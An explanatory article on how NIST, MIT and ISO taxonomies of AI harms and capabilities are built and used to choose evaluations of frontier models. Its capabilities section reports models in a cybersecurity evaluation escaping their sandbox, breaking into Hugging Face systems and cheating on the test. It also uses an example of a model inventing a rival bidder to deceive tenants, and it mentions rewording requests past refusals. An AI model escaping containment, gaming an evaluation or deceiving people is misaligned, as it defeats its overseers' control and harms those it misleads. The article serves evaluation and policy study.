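# Taxonomies of AI capabilities and harms, and how they are used to evaluate frontier models

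## What these taxonomies are and who writes them

A taxonomy of AI capabilities or harms sorts what AI models can do, or the damage they may contribute to, into categories with rules for what belongs in each. Standards bodies, regulators and AI developers write these taxonomies, and evaluators use them to choose tests for a new model. The main American examples come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. The European Union has its own taxonomy, in a code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose models.

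Suppose a team of evaluators receives a new model three weeks before its release. The team could choose from hundreds of tests. It could give the model exam questions in virology, have it attack a practice computer network, ask it for a phishing email, count how often it invents court cases, or compare how it rates identical job applications under different names. Every test takes staff time and computing, and some need outside experts, so the team can run only a small part of them in three weeks.

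A list of harms lets the team start from the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as an epidemic, a fraud or a wrong diagnosis. A list of capabilities starts with what the model may be able to do. With this list, the team may notice gaps in its plans, such as nine tests of hacking and none of biology. Neither list is much use alone, because the team cannot test directly for a harm like an epidemic, and it cannot tell from a high score in virology whether anyone is in more danger than before. The team also needs a reasoned account of how the capability could lead to the harm, and a test that fits that account.

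### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing when better ones appear. NIST's guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), instead uses the term "dual-use foundation model", which can still apply to a model after it leaves the frontier. "Dual-use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The guidance takes its definition from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Under that definition, the model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and can be used in many contexts. It also performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

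A capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped, whether or not it normally does it. A harm is a worsening of someone's situation, or of a shared good such as public trust, compared with a stated baseline. For example, being able to open a locked door without the key is a capability, and a burglary is one harm it can lead to. The same skill lets a locksmith help a locked-out tenant, and a burglary also requires a willing thief, an empty flat and neighbours who do not call the police. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly reasoned that the risk of a model being misused depends partly on what malicious people want and can afford, how companies build the model into their products, and what defences society already has.

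NIST (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1), points out that every claim of harm assumes a baseline scenario that the model makes worse, and that people can disagree about which baseline to use. The problem is greatest when the harm is a gap between groups. For example, a hiring tool may judge one group's applications less accurately than another's and still judge both more accurately than a hurried recruiter would. NIST avoids the dispute by choosing examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without any AI system.

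Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the severity of its consequences, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can be comparable risks. Ranking harms by risk requires estimates of both, which a bare list of harms doesn't include. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Many harms involve no misuse. For example, a model might invent a detail when summarizing a patient's records, leading the doctor to prescribe the wrong treatment.

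An evaluation is a planned procedure for finding something out about a model, usually a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The practice is young, and staff at NIST's AI centre have written that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. A taxonomy can help with the first problem, because an evaluator who files a test under a category is making a claim about what the test measures, but the taxonomy cannot show whether that claim is true.

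### NIST's framework and its profiles

All of NIST's guidance on these subjects is voluntary. The agency cannot fine developers for ignoring it, and developers do not need NIST's approval to release a model. The EU's code of practice is more closely tied to the law, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 in January 2023, for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI of any kind. It divides the work into four functions:

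- **Govern** covers an organisation's policies on risk and who answers for them.
- **Map** means working out where and how people will use a system, and what could go wrong for whom.
- **Measure** means assessing those risks and tracking them over time, by testing among other methods.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks to deal with first, and dealing with them.

For the team with three weeks, Govern establishes who has the authority to delay the release. Map identifies the harms worth worrying about, Measure includes the tests, and Manage is what the company does after seeing the results. Taxonomies of harms and capabilities belong mostly to Map and Measure. A draft of version 2.0, published on 9 December 2026, keeps the same four functions (NIST, 2026).

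Under each function, NIST sets out categories and subcategories of things for an organisation to do, not of harms. They are very general because they have to suit both a bank's credit model and a chatbot. NIST defines a "profile" as an implementation of the framework's functions, categories and subcategories for a particular setting, application or technology, taking account of the user's requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. A hospital could write one for software that reads scans. A cross-sectoral profile covers something that many industries use, such as cloud services or large language models.

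### The two main documents

AI 600-1, published in final form in July 2024, is NIST's cross-sectoral profile for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or other content. It serves as NIST's list of harms and describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from help with weapons to environmental damage. The descriptions of the risks take up about ten pages and the suggested actions about thirty-five. NIST drew on a public working group that considered only governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from), so the suggested actions lean towards those four subjects. The document gives evaluators a broad list of risks, but more advice on running an organisation than on building a test.

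AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers fewer harms but describes in more detail how a model might contribute to them. Its second public draft, from January 2025, covers only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's examples include developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and generating sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. The draft excludes specialised models that are not foundation models, although the institute acknowledged that people can misuse many of those too.

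AI 800-1 is about misuse by people, which does not fully match the definition of covered models it borrows from the executive order. One of the order's examples of a dangerous capability is evading human control through deception, which a model could do without a malicious person directing it.

The guidelines set seven objectives for developers: identify potential misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft where necessary, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they did all this. Developers use the taxonomies when identifying misuse and measuring risk. The institute linked capabilities to harms through what it called a threat profile. It also limited the guidelines to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

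NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announces the second draft of the guidelines, revised after more than 70 experts commented on the first. The new draft gives more weight to marginal risk and adds advice for developers who release their models openly. It also adds three appendices, which cover methods of measuring misuse risk, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. These appendices are the most useful part of the document for someone choosing tests.

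NIST has not published a final version of AI 800-1. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and on 6 December 2026 that draft was still the only entry for AI 800-1 in the list of news and publications for NIST's AI centre. Secondary pages are less clear. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology regulation, still had the status "processing consultation" in December 2025, with no event after the close of comments. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) calls the guide an active initiative "as of August 14, 2025" and gives the March 2025 comment deadline in the present tense. NIST may yet finish the document or replace it, but for now it is a draft almost two years old, and citing it as a NIST standard is inaccurate.

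NIST may have drafted a replacement for AI 800-1. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance at a task that comes from using a model. The draft is numbered SP 2400-801. NIST's taxonomy of attacks recently moved from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, so by the same pattern SP 2400-801 would be the new number for AI 800-1. But the numbering is weak evidence, and measuring uplift is only one part of managing misuse.

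### From Executive Order 14110 to "Super Intelligence"

Both documents began with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to produce a generative AI companion to the risk framework, which became AI 600-1. It also called for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models, which became AI 800-1. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute to continue the work the order had started.

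President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five days after the institute released the second draft of AI 800-1. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a record in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. The revocation cancelled the instruction to write the two documents but not the documents themselves. NIST's catalogue, which credits AI 600-1 to Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), still listed AI 600-1 in December 2025. However, the central definition in AI 800-1 relies on the order, which no longer has legal force.

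In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, as the U.S. Department of Commerce said at the time, and kept publishing in the same numbered series. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for example, sought comments on a draft of AI 800-2 until the end of March 2026. By late November 2026 the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

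The centre's remit affects which categories receive government attention. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems and opposes foreign regulations that it considers burdensome to American technology. Most of the twelve risks in AI 600-1, including bias and invented facts, fall outside the centre's focus.

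The newest name for AI is "super intelligence", or SI. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the change applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to old rules, contracts and grants. In law, SI means what the statutes already define as AI. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute.

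Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In a NIST title, "SI-driven uplift" means the help that people get from AI models, including ordinary ones. Giella found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI".

### The taxonomy of attacks

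NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which is easy to confuse with the taxonomies described so far. It released a draft of SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on 9 November 2026, and comments are open until 18 December. Hamin (2026) wrote the draft with four co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. According to NIST's bulletin announcing the draft (NIST, 2026), it focuses on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions on a user's behalf, and includes a new index of attacks on them.

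The attack taxonomy covers what people do to models, while AI 600-1 and AI 800-1 cover what models do or what people do with them. This difference is easy to miss because the documents share vocabulary. In the attack taxonomy, a "capability" is something the attacker has, such as access to the training data or control over a web page that the model will read. The taxonomy lists ways to attack a model, so an evaluator can't use it as a list of model capabilities to test.

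Attacks on a model and misuse of a model overlap in practice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply once someone rewords the request or adds text to it. Doing so is an attack on the model and can also be the first step in misusing it. Information security, one of the twelve risks in AI 600-1, covers both models that make hacking easier and models that hackers target. A team that files its tests under that heading has to record which of the two it tested, because a model that resists every attack may still be very good at hacking.

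## How harms are sorted into categories

The twelve risks in AI 600-1 are listed alphabetically, with no ranking between, for example, electricity use and help with nuclear weapons. NIST labels each risk by what are roughly its outcome (the damage), its object (what suffers the damage) or its source (what triggers it). NIST does not specify which of the three each label describes, so the last column below is an interpretation.

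| Risk in AI 600-1 | What it covers | What the label names |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design skills for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Source: help from the model |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated, that may mislead users | Source: model behaviour |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, stereotyping, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | Source: type of output |
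| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data | Object |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the computing that models need | Outcome |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Amplified prejudice, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike | Part source, part outcome |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, avoiding it without reason or becoming attached to it | Source: condition of use |
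| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of misleading content, including organised disinformation | Object |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and AI systems as new targets for hackers | Object |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets | Object |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented, and similar material | Source: type of output |
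| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked | Source: condition of production |

Only some of NIST's categories are harms in the sense of someone ending up worse off. Environmental impact is itself a harm. Value-chain integration is a condition that can lead to harm, though a company may build on an unvetted dataset without any harm resulting. Confabulation is a behaviour, and NIST notes that invented content can be desirable in images, sound and video. The category "CBRN Information or Capabilities" is partly about capability. NIST points out that making a chemical or biological weapon would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure, so the category covers an early step towards an attack.

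Almost every category on the list requires a different kind of evaluation. To assess environmental impact, evaluators need to measure electricity use. For value-chain integration, they need to audit contracts and data records. They can assess the CBRN category by questioning the model, but for human-AI configuration they need to watch people use it.

NIST offers two other ways to describe the twelve risks, but neither separates them much. It links each risk to the qualities of trustworthy AI in its risk framework, such as "safe" or "privacy enhanced", and at least nine of the twelve are linked to "safe". It also describes four dimensions along which risks vary: the stage of the system's life, the scope of the problem, its source and its time scale. It doesn't place the twelve risks on these dimensions, because a risk's position depends on the model and how people use it.

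### The three-way regrouping

In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to sort the twelve risks further, partly derived from the UK's international report on the safety of advanced AI:

- Technical or model risks: confabulation, dangerous or violent recommendations, data privacy, value chain and component integration, and harmful bias and homogenization.
- Misuse by humans: CBRN information or capabilities, data privacy, human-AI configuration, obscene content, information integrity and information security.
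- Ecosystem or societal risks: data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property.

These groups suit evaluators better, because they separate what goes wrong inside a model from what people do with it. But the twelve risks produce fourteen entries, because data privacy appears in all three groups. A model may repeat someone's medical details from its training data without anyone trying to extract them. A stalker may use a model to work out where someone lives from scattered posts. Developers may train on the personal data of millions of people who never agreed to it. Each of these problems needs a different kind of evaluation. The third requires knowing what is in the training data rather than testing the model, and NIST says most developers do not disclose that data.

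Other placements are harder to defend. NIST lists human-AI configuration only under misuse, yet a doctor who trusts a wrong summary has not misused anything. It also lists information integrity under misuse, although its own description of that risk includes false content that spreads by accident. It classes homogenization as a model risk, but one page earlier it gives "algorithmic monocultures", where many organisations rely on the same model and so fail together, as an example of a problem beyond any single system. The footnote also uses a name, "dangerous or violent recommendations", that is not among the twelve and is apparently left over from an earlier version. NIST presents the regrouping as only one possibility and acknowledges that some risks span more than one group. The regrouping is useful for discussion, but an evaluator who needs to assign each case to a single group will have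 to write additional rules.

### What overlap costs an evaluator

Suppose a criminal uses a model to copy a woman's voice, then phones her father and asks for money. NIST's AI 600-1 has no category called fraud, but this case could fall under four others. Under intellectual property, NIST discusses imitating a person's voice without permission. Information integrity includes fraudulent content that impersonates others, information security includes phishing, and data privacy covers biometric data, which a voice can be.

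The most likely result is that nobody tests the case, even though the summary of results will show all four categories as covered. A company may give each heading to a different team, and each team may reasonably assume that another is testing it. Or each may test the part nearest to its usual work, so that one checks imitations of famous singers, another checks phishing emails, and nobody tries a private person's voice in a phone call.

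When categories overlap, an evaluator can also count one fault twice. NIST discusses memorisation, where a model reproduces passages from its training data, under both data privacy and intellectual property. An evaluator can test for it by giving the model the opening of a document and checking whether it continues the text word for word. If the model fails and the evaluator counts failed categories, this defect adds two to the total, which is more than a more serious defect would add if it fell under only one category.

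Responsibility is hardest to assign when a harm needs two things to go wrong. Suppose a model invents a detail in 2 of every 100 summaries it writes for patients' records. If doctors catch nine out of ten of these errors, 2 summaries in 1,000 mislead a doctor. If they come to trust the system and catch only half, 10 in 1,000 do. The harm grows fivefold, but the model's score for confabulation stays the same. NIST warns that excessive deference to automated systems can make confabulation worse, but it lists the two in separate categories.

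The developer can measure the first number and the hospital can measure the second, but there may be no one responsible for multiplying them. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its risk framework, notes that organisations developing a system often don't know how others will use it. Those who deploy it may not realise that their use creates risks the developer did not foresee.

NIST divides harms among its documents in a similar way. In the first draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on misuse, NIST left out bias, discrimination and hallucination and referred readers to the risk framework and AI 600-1. But AI 800-1 and AI 600-1 both cover sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. If a company assigns a separate team to each of these two documents, both teams are responsible for those images, but only one is responsible for bias.

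Overlap between categories is less of a problem when an organisation uses the list as a checklist for discussion, which is closer to what NIST wrote it for. Some harms will be discussed twice, but that may be worth the extra time if it keeps them from being missed. Overlap is a bigger problem when someone counts the categories or uses them to divide up work.

### Worse than what?

NIST warns in a footnote that a gap between groups makes the baseline for harm disputed. In an invented example, a clinic's receptionists working without AI send 80 of every 100 English-speaking patients to the right department, but only 60 of every 100 Somali-speaking patients. With a model, the figures are 95 and 70. Both groups are better off than before the model, but the clinic is further from a standard of equal service because the gap has grown from 20 points to 25. More testing would not settle which baseline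 to use, since both sides of that disagreement accept the same four numbers.

Now suppose the model's figures are 95 and 55. Somali speakers are worse off than before and further behind other patients, so this counts as a harm under both baselines. NIST's examples are cases like this one. NIST also says that such cases can arise when people wrongly trust a system to work equally well for everyone. The clinic's manager might see the figure of 95, assume it holds for all patients, and dismiss the interpreters.

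This choice keeps NIST's examples uncontroversial, but it doesn't settle what belongs in the category. The definition of harmful bias covers differences in performance that result in discrimination, with no mention of how people fared before. NIST also reports that image generators underrepresent women and racial minorities when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. To turn that into a test, an evaluator needs a correct proportion. A model could pass if that proportion is the share of women among today's chief executives, and fail if it is their share of the population. The evaluator could also use their share in the stock photographs a designer would otherwise have bought.

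A baseline also has to be measured, and there may be little time to do it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls for some measure of human performance for systems meant to assist or replace people, and acknowledges that this is difficult because AI systems carry out tasks differently. The clinic has to record its receptionists' results before it starts using the model, because nobody could reconstruct them five years later, with new staff who have always had the model.

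Categories of harm other than bias also raise the question of what would have happened without the model. For misuse, this is the question of marginal risk, or how much risk the model adds to what already exists. For the environment, NIST cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from San Francisco to New York. That figure is a total, and measuring the harm would also require an estimate of what people would have emitted without the model. NIST wrote in 2024 that there was no agreed method of estimating the environmental impact of generative AI.

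### Risks that NIST called speculative

In 2024, NIST limited AI 600-1 to risks that already had empirical evidence behind them. It left out speculative risks that might arise in more advanced systems, so the document has no heading for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. NIST considered unknown risks hard to define or evaluate, and the science of measuring AI immature, but said that later versions could add speculative risks. For a company that wanted to use a chatbot that year, a list of documented problems was probably more useful than a list of possible ones.

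The rule has a flaw when evaluators use the list to choose tests. A risk is listed only if there is evidence for it, and much of the evidence about new models comes from tests. If evaluators test only for listed risks, evidence for an unlisted risk has to come from an accident or from a researcher working outside the list.

NIST did not apply the rule strictly, either. Its description of the CBRN risk begins with what generative AI may enable "in the future". NIST cites studies that found language models of the time gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, and says that some of the capabilities it describes were out of reach of existing tools. This risk was therefore at least partly speculative by the standard NIST set for other risks. NIST most likely included it because the executive order behind the document named these weapons. By contrast, the first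 draft of NIST's AI 800-1 openly covered emerging risks, such as a model helping to develop a new biological weapon, together with current harms.

NIST's recent work on incidents divides harms differently. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, summarises a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Misuse and malfunction match the first two groups in the 2024 footnote. Unintended actions are a new category that suits systems acting on a user's behalf, because these can do damage without producing a false statement or an offensive picture. The societal group has no counterpart, perhaps because slow damage to the climate or to public trust is not an incident that someone can report and respond to.

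### Sorting by victim, by source and by cause

The older risk framework groups harms by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems. Harm to people includes damage to a person's rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and harm to society. Harm to organisations includes disrupted operations, lost money, security breaches and a damaged reputation. Ecosystems include the natural environment and, in the *Framing AI risks* paraphrase of NIST's chart, the global financial system and supply chains.

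This scheme helps developers identify victims they might otherwise forget. The father who lost his money never used the model, and NIST notes that the communities a system harms are not always its users. A team that tests only conversations between a user and a model will miss such people. But the scheme doesn't help a team decide what to test, because a harm like "harm to reputation" could follow from almost any failure. It also lists a company's own losses alongside injuries to other people, so a company could fill in most of the list while thinking only about itself.

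ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 international standard that gives guidance on managing AI risk, starts from sources of risk rather than harms. It applies ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, to AI. An annex lists sources of risk, including a complex environment, a lack of transparency, the level of automation, problems specific to machine learning (such as poor training data), hardware faults and immature technology. Engineers can use the list to decide where to look before anything has gone wrong. It fits the hospital case well, since both the machine learning and the level of automation matter there, but it fits the voice fraud less well because the model works as designed and the danger comes from the caller.

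The most thorough attempt to combine cause and effect is a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) started from 17,288 articles and found 43 that classify AI risks. Expert recommendations up to December 2025 added 31 more. The researchers extracted every category and subcategory of risk from these 74 documents, 1,725 in the March 2026 version. The collection is still growing, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reported nine new frameworks and about 200 new risk categories in a single release.

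Slattery and colleagues classify each entry twice. The first classification is by cause, and it has three parts:

- Entity: whether a human decision or an AI system's decision causes the risk.
- Intent: whether the result was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The second classification has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Most of the subdomains are narrower than NIST's categories. For example, fraud and scams have their own subdomain.

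Using two classifications largely solves the problem of how to sort data privacy harms. The leaked medical record and the stalker's search belong to the same subdomain but are classified under different causes, because an AI system leaked the record unintentionally and a person ran the search on purpose. An evaluator can therefore see that testing for one provides little evidence about the other. The MIT scheme also divides two of NIST's broadest categories. It separates attacks on AI systems from attacks that use them, and accidental falsehood from deliberate disinformation.

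However, the two classifications do not fully separate cause from effect, because one of the seven domains, "Malicious actors and misuse", is itself a cause. A deliberate cyberattack therefore counts as intentional in both classifications, and a harm such as false political content falls into different domains depending on the motive of the person behind it.

Here is how the two running examples come out under each scheme. The placements are again interpretations.

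| Scheme | Cloned voice used for fraud | Invented detail in a patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1's twelve risks | Information integrity, information security, intellectual property or data privacy | Confabulation or human-AI configuration |
| The footnote's three groups | Any of the three, depending on the heading chosen | Model risk or misuse, depending on the heading chosen |
| Risk framework 1.0 | People, and perhaps the father's bank | People, and the hospital |
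| MIT, by cause | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| MIT, by domain | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | False or misleading information, or overreliance |

The figure of 1,725 counts entries rather than separate dangers, since the same danger may appear in dozens of frameworks under different names, or in one framework as both a category and a subcategory. The number of entries in a domain shows how much attention its harms have received, not how likely or serious they are. For example, only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting, which may mean that the risk is small or that few people had considered it.

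### Whether different people sort the same way

A category is only useful for comparing models if different evaluators put the same case in it. This is simple to test. Give two people the same 100 incident reports, have them sort the reports separately, and count the matches. Since some matches would occur by luck, researchers usually correct for them with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

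If the two people agree on 70 of 100 reports and would agree on 20 by chance alone, kappa is (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for the twelve risks in NIST's AI 600-1 or for the MIT classifications. This is a serious omission, because people use these lists to compare results across companies. AI 600-1 would probably get a mediocre result, because the voice fraud could reasonably go under four of its risks and NIST has no rule for choosing between them.

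The MIT project provides some indirect evidence. Its researchers could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%) by cause and 1,506 by domain. Of those they could not classify by cause, 136 had too little information and 87 were not risks by the project's definition. One framework, for example, listed regulation without explaining how it was a risk. Among the entries they classified, 21% went into "other" for the entity responsible, because the source was unclear or because the risk came from people and AI systems acting together. These numbers measure how vague the original frameworks were, not how often readers disagree, since two careful readers might agree that an entry is vague. Still, if the people who write about a risk often don't specify who causes it, evaluators using their categories will have to guess.

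Slattery and colleagues also describe confusion over terms. "Privacy" may mean that a model doesn't leak its training data, or that a government doesn't watch its citizens, so two companies could both report testing for privacy and have no test in common. The researchers found that many taxonomies aim to include everything at the expense of keeping categories separate, and that few explain how they will be revised.

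### The politics of the categories

Administrations differ on whether a government agency should ask companies to track how much electricity a model uses or how often it makes false statements. Both can be measured, but evidence cannot settle whether an agency should ask companies to track them. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to revise its risk framework and eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on the web version of the framework's opening section, *Executive Summary* (2023).

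All three subjects are close to domains in the MIT database, which means many other framework writers consider them relevant to AI. A supporter of the request could answer that this agreement proves little, and that an official list that includes misinformation encourages officials to decide which opinions are false. A critic could reply that a chatbot that gives the wrong closing time for polling stations can keep people from voting, even if NIST doesn't list misinformation as a risk. NIST also made a choice when it included the subjects. In 2024 it gave environmental impact its own heading although there was no agreed way to measure it, but gave none to risks from more advanced systems because evidence was lacking.

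The request concerns the 2023 framework, and NIST's notice does not mention AI 600-1. If NIST made the same edits to that document's twelve risks, they would affect some tests much more than others. Evaluators could still test for false statements under confabulation. They could also record a hiring tool's lower accuracy for one group as an accuracy failure, although the word "discrimination" might disappear from the report. Energy use and emissions fall only under environmental impacts, so removing that category would remove them from the list.

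Slattery and colleagues quote a joint roadmap in which the United States and the European Union called shared terms and taxonomies essential to managing AI risk across borders. Each subject that one side deletes and the other keeps also makes their results harder to compare. NIST is now taking public comments on the draft of version 2.0, which it calls the SI Risk Management Framework.

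## How capabilities are sorted into categories

A model's result on a test can depend on what the model can do (capability), what it tends to do (propensity), or what its surroundings let it do (affordance). Anyone who writes or uses a list of capabilities has to separate these three, because each needs a different test and a different remedy.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

Capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and well equipped, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model's affordances include its tools, its internet access and the number of people who use it.

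Suppose a rental agency uses a model to negotiate with prospective tenants. Testers instruct the model to invent a rival bidder, and it does so convincingly enough that 30 of 50 volunteers raise their offers. When the testers remove that instruction and tell the model only to get a good price, it never invents a bidder in 500 further negotiations. The model is capable of this deception but shows no propensity for it in this setting. A team that ran only the 500 negotiations might report that the model does not deceive people, although a dishonest agency could make it lie with one line of instructions.

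Now suppose another model writes persuasive political propaganda and adds it to its answers even when nobody asks for it, but runs on one researcher's laptop with no internet connection. The model has both the capability and the propensity to produce propaganda, but the researcher is its only reader. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that AI can produce propaganda at scale, but political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms. Connecting the model to ten thousand social media accounts would make it much more dangerous without changing its capability or propensity.

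A single convincing lie is enough to show that a model can deceive, but many clumsy attempts don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have written poor instructions. Propensity is how often a model does something when it is free to choose, so measuring it takes many trials under conditions close to real use. Evaluators may be able to assess affordances without questioning the model, by reading the deployment plan to find out which tools and accounts the model will have.

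Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its propensity to comply but may leave the underlying capability intact. For this reason, the U.S. AI Safety Institute counts a model as a dual-use foundation model even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people from using its unsafe capabilities.

The boundary between capability and affordance is less clear, because a "well equipped" model is one with tools, and tools are affordances. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cites pilot studies, run jointly with its British counterpart, in which models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run Python code and bioinformatics software. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raised this problem in its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1 and recommended assessing a model's capabilities both on their own and with tools and supporting software. The second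 draft advises evaluators to get the best performance they can by adjusting prompts, software and training. The resulting score reflects both the model and these adjustments, so it means little unless the adjustments are recorded.

Affordances can also change during a test, so evaluators cannot assume that a model with strong enough skills will stay limited to the access they gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had used their hacking skills to escape their isolated environment and get internet access, which OpenAI had withheld. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS describes this as a case of dangerous capability and misalignment converging.

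### NIST's table of chemical and biological tasks

NIST's most detailed list of capabilities is a table at the end of the appendix on chemical and biological misuse in the second draft of AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute offers the table as an example, with seven categories of task. In the table, "agent" means a chemical or biological agent, such as a toxin or a virus, and "in silico" means on a computer.

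| Category | Use grade | Potential benefit | Potential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge integration | Mixed dual-use | Faster research | Easier planning of dangerous experiments |
| Laboratory assistance | High-impact dual-use | More accurate and efficient laboratory work | Less expertise needed for dangerous experiments |
| Laboratory automation | High-impact dual-use | Cheaper and faster research | Harmful work that people can automate or outsource |
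| Agent acquisition/synthesis | High-impact dual-use | Faster work on countermeasures | Less expertise needed to obtain dangerous agents |
| Design/in silico testing of agents | High-impact dual-use | Better understanding of agents | Deliberately more harmful pathogens |
| Weaponization/dissemination | Predominantly harmful | Very limited | Direct help with using agents as weapons |
| Biosecurity circumvention | Predominantly harmful | None, apart from testing models and systems | Evasion of safety and security controls |

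Each category also has three to five example tasks that an evaluator could measure, for a total of 28 tasks. They range from ordinary scientific work, such as reviewing the literature, to tasks with almost no innocent purpose.

The grades are meant to help developers choose safeguards. For mixed dual-use capabilities, the institute suggests that basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. For high-impact ones, a developer might also verify the user's affiliation with a recognised institution and monitor more closely for misuse. Predominantly harmful capabilities may call for highly restricted access and continuous monitoring. A developer can block these with little effect on honest users. Blocking laboratory assistance, however, would also stop a vaccine researcher from getting help with a failed experiment, so checking users' identities makes more sense in that case.

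The grades combine how much legitimate use a capability has with how much harm it could do, so they are not a ranking of danger. The two factors can vary separately, and a capability with few legitimate uses and little potential for harm has no obvious grade. Four of the seven categories are graded high-impact dual-use, so the grades cannot help a team choose which of those four to test if it has time for only two. Checking users' identities works only while the developer controls access. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes elsewhere in the draft that developers can do very little to withdraw a model or prevent changes to it once its weights (the numbers set during training) are widely available.

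The categories follow several principles at once, much like the twelve risks in AI 600-1. Scientific knowledge integration is a general skill, agent acquisition is a stage in making a weapon, and biosecurity circumvention is a purpose. Laboratory assistance differs from laboratory automation mostly in whether a person or the model operates the tools, which is partly a matter of affordance. Two evaluators might reasonably disagree about whether a model that gives step-by-step instructions for producing an agent belongs under assistance or synthesis.

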